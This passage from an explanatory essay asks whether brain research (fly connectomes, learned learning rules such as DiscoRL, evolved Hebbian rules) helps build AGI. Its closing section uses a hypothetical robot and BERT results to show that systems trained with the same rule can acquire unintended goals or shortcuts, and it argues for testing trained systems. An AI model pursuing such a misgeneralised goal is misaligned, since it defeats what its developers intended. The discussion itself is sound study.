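Some of this work now concerns learning. In a study of the elephantnose fish led by Columbia University, researchers mapped the wiring of part of a cerebellum-like circuit that predicts sensory signals, then combined the map with other information to model how the circuit learns. Januszewski and Jain, whose team at Google contributed, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date. This is extraction on a small scale. The next targets include a fully checked map of the brain of a larval zebrafish, which is transparent, so researchers can record its neurons' activity as well as their connections.

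### A simulated fly

A connectome can also be the starting point for a copy of a brain. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the simulation cycle behind the video, which repeats every 15 milliseconds of simulated time.

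1. Events in the virtual world activate the corresponding sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg, for example, activates taste neurons.
2. A brain model based on a real fly's connectome calculates how the activity spreads through about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections.
3. The program reads the activity of a few *descending neurons*, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and turns it into simple commands such as "turn" or "walk forward".
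4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, convert the commands into movements of a body with 87 joints. The movements change what the fly senses next.

Eon Systems lists many limitations. The team used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Visual input has little effect on the fly's behaviour. The model neurons are much simpler than real ones, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. The company says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

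Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed that making a virtual fly walk proves little about whether its brain model is accurate. Brunton's team connected a simulated worm's nervous system, with about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly's body. They then made the fly walk by using reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's signals into leg movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, thinks a random network connected the same way might do as well. Comparing each model with a randomly wired one would be a good test. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepts that the company's virtual fly is not a full copy and suggests calling it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

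The objection is strongest for walking, which Eon's trained controllers handle. Feeding and grooming are better evidence, because an earlier version of the brain model, which had no body, had already responded appropriately to sugar and to touch on the antennae. The connectome evidently contains useful information about such reflexes. But a simulated fly that cannot form memories still lacks much of what makes one brain different from another.

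A copy of a person would have to meet a much higher standard. Byrnes doubts that a scan of every neuron and synapse would be enough to preserve someone's personality, since other cells and continuously varying signals may matter too, especially in the brainstem. He expects AGI to arrive before such a copy is possible.

### The brain's rewards and instincts

A good learning algorithm does not determine what is worth learning, which may be the best reason to study the brain even after someone has found such an algorithm. In Byrnes's account, training signals from the brainstem and hypothalamus make a baby pay attention to speech, for example, and much of human kindness, jealousy and shame may begin in these regions.

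Byrnes thinks that understanding human social instincts would be "awfully helpful" for building an AGI whose goals suit people, though he does not think an AGI needs such instincts itself. He also expects them to be harder to understand than the cortex. This is a problem for his argument because the second premise is weakest for the part of the brain that may hold the most useful information about human values.

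Wiring maps might help more with instincts than with memories. Instincts are much the same across a species, so a circuit traced in one animal should help researchers understand the others. Researchers can already use male and female fly maps to look for the neurons behind courtship and aggression. One type of neuron, for example, has two branches in males that it lacks in females. Tracing the circuit behind human compassion would be far harder, and nobody knows how closely code could express its purpose.

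### How hard a short rule is to find

People who design learning algorithms directly avoid these problems, but they have to find an algorithm that works, and even a short one can be hard to find. A formula of 125 characters is 1,000 bits of text, and there are about 10³⁰¹ different files of that length. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. Studying a brain could show researchers which kinds of rule are worth trying, which would narrow the search.

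Deep learning suggests that designers can often build capable systems without first discovering the cortex's learning rule. By 2019, as Lillicrap and Kording note, trained networks recognised images about as well as people and played Go at a high level. Language models followed, and they now help to prove theorems. Designers trained these systems with backpropagation, which neurons cannot use in its standard form.

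This is strong evidence that people can build capable systems without first working out how the brain works. It does not show that neuroscience was useless, because artificial neurons and other parts of the design were partly inspired by biology. Nor does it show that existing learning rules are the best available. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* points out that adapting a reinforcement learning algorithm to a sufficiently new kind of task, such as moving from video games to robotics, takes substantial effort, expertise and computation. The paper presents Dreamer, an algorithm designed to work across many domains without such adaptation.

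### Learning rules that computers find

A computer can also search for the learning rule. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), a program learned a rule by training agents on toy problems, and the rule then worked reasonably well on Atari games that it had never met. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expanded the approach in a paper in *Nature*. Their method, DiscoRL, works like this:

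1. Many agents play different games. Besides choosing actions, each agent makes extra predictions that have no fixed meaning at the start.
2. A shared neural network, the *meta-network*, looks at an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. This network is the learning rule.
3. The program measures how well the agents play after these changes.
4. It calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly.
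5. After many rounds, the program freezes the meta-network, which can then train new agents on new games.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first learning rule is useless. One version of the rule, Disco57, was developed on 57 Atari games and then successfully trained agents in two other collections of games. A second version, Disco103, was developed on games from those collections as well, and the researchers tested both versions on three further games, including the dungeon game NetHack. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several demanding benchmarks, and that the rules improved as the number and variety of training games increased.

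The search used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). That independent study also tested Disco103 in a different setting and compared it with DQN, an older algorithm that people designed. The agents were small networks that received short lists of numbers instead of images, and each trained for 4 million steps. Each score is an average over five agents, and higher scores are better.

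| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN won on four of the six tasks. This does not contradict the results in *Nature*, where the agents used larger networks, saw images and trained for up to 200 million steps, but it shows that a rule can be excellent in one setting and mediocre in another. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) also raises the open question of how a rule developed with single agents performs when an agent has a teammate that is also learning.

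Gaspard's main experiment was a search that used much less computation, about 616 hours of graphics-processor time. Its training games were random neural networks. On all 26 test games, the new rule did better than the untrained rule it started from, but DQN still outperformed it on most of them.

Machine-made rules weaken one of Lillicrap and Kording's premises, that the training recipe is short and people understand it. The learning rule Disco103 is itself a trained neural network, so it has learned content of its own. Oh and colleagues could partly interpret it, finding for instance that some of its predictions anticipate large rewards or how varied the agent's later choices will be, but this isn't enough to write the rule down. The search program may still be short, in which case the rule's complexity comes from the games and the computation, as it does in any other trained network.

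Other searches produce rules that people can read. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), language models proposed changes to GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning. They wrote the code, tested it and used the results to choose the next change. They found better variants, with identifiable reasons for the improvement. Each candidate required a full training run, so the models could test only a limited number.

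Searches can also borrow a constraint from biology. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, started with an extended Hebbian rule:

change = m × (A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D)

Here x and y are the activities on the two sides of a connection, m is a shared signal that plays the role of dopamine, and A, B, C and D are numbers that evolution must find. If every connection has its own four numbers, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs needs 40,000 numbers for its 10,000 connections, so the rule is longer than a list of the weights. Wang and colleagues instead gave four numbers to each neuron and multiplied the values from the two sides of each connection, which reduces the total to 800. They evolved such rules for navigating random mazes. In very difficult mazes, networks that started from random connections and used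 about 1,300 evolved numbers did better than a more conventional design with over 20,000. The idea of a genomic bottleneck helped design a learning rule here, although nobody had extracted one from a brain.

### Why the rule does not settle the goals

A good learning rule, whatever its source, does not determine what a system will know or want. Knowledge is the simpler case, because changing the data file is enough to change what microgpt learns.

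Goals are harder to see. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and every bin in its training is blue. It could learn to look for bins or for blue containers. Both would earn the same rewards, so we cannot tell from the training results which one it has learned. The difference would appear only later, perhaps when someone leaves a blue suitcase on the floor. The hundred copies of BERT diverged in a similar way when researchers tested them on rearranged sentences.

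Even the level of skill can vary between systems trained with the same rule. Gaspard used the new machine-made rule to train five agents on Space Invaders, changing only the random seed. Three scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34. This experiment and the BERT experiment show that checking the rule does not remove the need to check the trained system. Neither shows how often a capable system would acquire a dangerous goal, because this one measured scores and the BERT one concerned a shortcut in reading.

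The four projects differ in where the system's goals come from. An accurate copy of a person would have that person's goals, good or bad, because a copy includes learned content. A program that used only the cortex's learning algorithm would not, so its designers would have to supply the rewards, as they do for any other reinforcement learning system. Byrnes separates the question of whether brain-inspired AGI is likely from the question of whether it would be better for humanity than other kinds, and in 2020 he was undecided on the second.

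Adding human-like rewards would help only up to a point. People share most of their instincts but grow up to want very different things, because their values also depend on their experience. Developers who want to influence a system's goals therefore have to consider the rewards and the training data as well as the learning rule, and then test the system in situations where different goals would lead to different behavior.
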